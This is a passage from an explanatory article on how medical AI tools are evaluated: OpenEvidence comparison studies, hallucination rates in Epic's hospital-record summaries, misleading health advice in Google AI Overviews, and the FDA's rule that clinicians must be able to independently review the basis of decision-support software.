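OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It argued that the general models had probably seen the benchmark questions in training. It also accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, because they had asked it for access to its technology for their own product. Eric Oermann, who led the study, replied that the researchers had disclosed their interests as the journal required. The objection about training data doesn't apply to the 100 real queries, which two outside experts told Spichak were the most convincing part of the study. But the researchers published only samples of those queries, so others can't repeat the test.

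In the second comparison, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared pairs of anonymous answers to 620 questions in their own specialties. The physicians rated OpenEvidence above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on accuracy, usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins was 24.7 percentage points higher than its share of losses.

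The questions came from OpenEvidence's users, and the company ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the task. The researchers have no affiliation with the company and published the questions, answers and ratings. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers, but by a smaller margin.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of retrieval. In the second, all the general models could search the web, so every answer may have drawn on retrieved text. Preferences also don't measure how often the preferred answers were dangerous. A tool could win every comparison and still omit a vital warning in one answer out of 50. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes.

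### A summary tool inside the hospital record

Some tools retrieve from the patient's own record instead of the medical literature. In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki and colleagues evaluated IP Insights, a tool from the records company Epic that summarises a hospital patient's notes. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that in that evaluation, across 706 summaries from a seven-hospital system, the tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes.

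The researchers built an automatic detector that split the summaries into single facts and checked them for hallucinations. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts. Yesil Science concludes that the tool fabricated nearly one fact in eight, which assumes that every flag was correct. Physicians had checked the detector's verdicts on 295 facts from only five summaries and agreed with 96.95% of them. If the detector wrongly flagged 3% of sound facts, the true rate would be closer to 9%, which is still far too high to use the summaries unchecked.

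The 5.8% is harder to interpret because hospital notes repeat one another, and a good summary may need only a few of them. But a doctor who reads the summary can't tell whether the other 94% contained an allergy or a failed treatment. When the tool produced two summaries for the same patient, they had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs, so what a doctor learns may depend on which version appears.

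In the researchers' survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little checking. Doctors who do check can still miss errors. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a trial of another tool in Epic's record system on 100 hospital admissions. Junior doctors edited less of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, even though senior doctors found more errors in the AI-written ones.

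### Health summaries in Google

Patients mostly use search engines to ask medical questions. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that AI Overviews had included misleading health advice. One included advice for people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. The charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this wrong and dangerous, because patients who can't take in enough calories may become too weak for treatment. Another, on normal liver blood test results, listed numbers without accounting for age, sex or ethnicity.

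Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots. As far as the company could tell, the overviews had linked to well-known, reputable sources and recommended asking an expert. Google later removed the overviews for some searches about liver tests.

A few examples can't establish how often this happens, and Google's sources for health questions are generally credible. But the reply doesn't address the complaint about the liver tests, because each number may match a reputable page and still mislead a reader whose normal range is different. Xu and colleagues would count such an overview as fully supported in their 94.8% figure for health claims.

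### The American rule on independent review

In the United States, the law gives developers of clinical tools a reason to show their sources. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains on its page for *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that a December 2016 act of Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Software must meet four criteria to be excluded. The fourth, quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, is that the software must be intended to let health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on it when they diagnose or treat a patient. If a tool fails this test, the FDA can regulate it as a device.

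The current guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaces a version issued three weeks earlier. Unlike the 2022 guidance, it allows a tool to give a single recommendation instead of a list if only one is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met.

The FDA remains strict about urgent decisions. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency holds that software for time-critical decisions may not allow an independent review, but it doesn't define "time-critical". The National Law Review adds that the FDA also considers how automated the software is.

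According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended patients, the inputs the software needs and how they developed and validated the algorithm. The software should also show the clinician relevant facts about the patient, including what is unknown, according to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*. Covington notes that the guidance does not address AI and covers only tools for professionals, so it does not cover health summaries for the public.

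### Does a citation meet the condition?

A doctor might ask what dose of a drug to give a patient with poor kidney function. If the tool answers from stored knowledge and the software then attaches a guideline that happens to give the same dose, the guideline had no effect on the answer.

If "basis" means whatever produced the recommendation, the guideline is not the basis, and the doctor cannot review the actual one. If it means the medical grounds for the recommendation, the citation may be enough, because a doctor who finds the dose for such patients in the guideline can rely on that and ignore how the tool arrived at its answer. The second reading seems to fit the rule's purpose better, because the law concerns what the doctor relies on. But this is an interpretation, and guidance that doesn't discuss AI can't confirm it.

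Even on the second reading, a citation is enough only if the doctor can check the whole recommendation against it. Suppose the tool lowered the dose because of another drug in the patient's record, using stored knowledge about how the two interact. The cited guideline supports the usual dose and doesn't mention the other drug, so the doctor can't use it to check the reduction. The doctor also can't tell from a link to one guideline that the search missed a warning in another document.

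The doctor also needs time to check the answer. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, researchers spent between 10 and 60 minutes checking the answers for each evidence review. Those questions were broader than one about a dose, but a doctor with a patient in the room may have only a minute or two. Family doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said that looking at the references gave them a sense of security. One of them described checking which sources a tool had used. This is quicker than reading the sources, but the doctor can't tell from it whether they support the answer.

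A tool comes closer to meeting the condition if it places the exact, dated passage next to each claim and marks any claim that has none. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that links individual claims to guideline text. The study cites a randomised experiment in which clinicians trusted such answers much more than answers with conventional explanations. More trust is an improvement only if the links are correct, so the developer also has to measure how often they are.

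The tool should also list which of the patient's details it used and which it could not find, such as a kidney test result. Developers could also run the edited-page test on the guidelines and publish the result with the validation details that the FDA already recommends. Hospitals would then know how often the advice changes when the guideline does.
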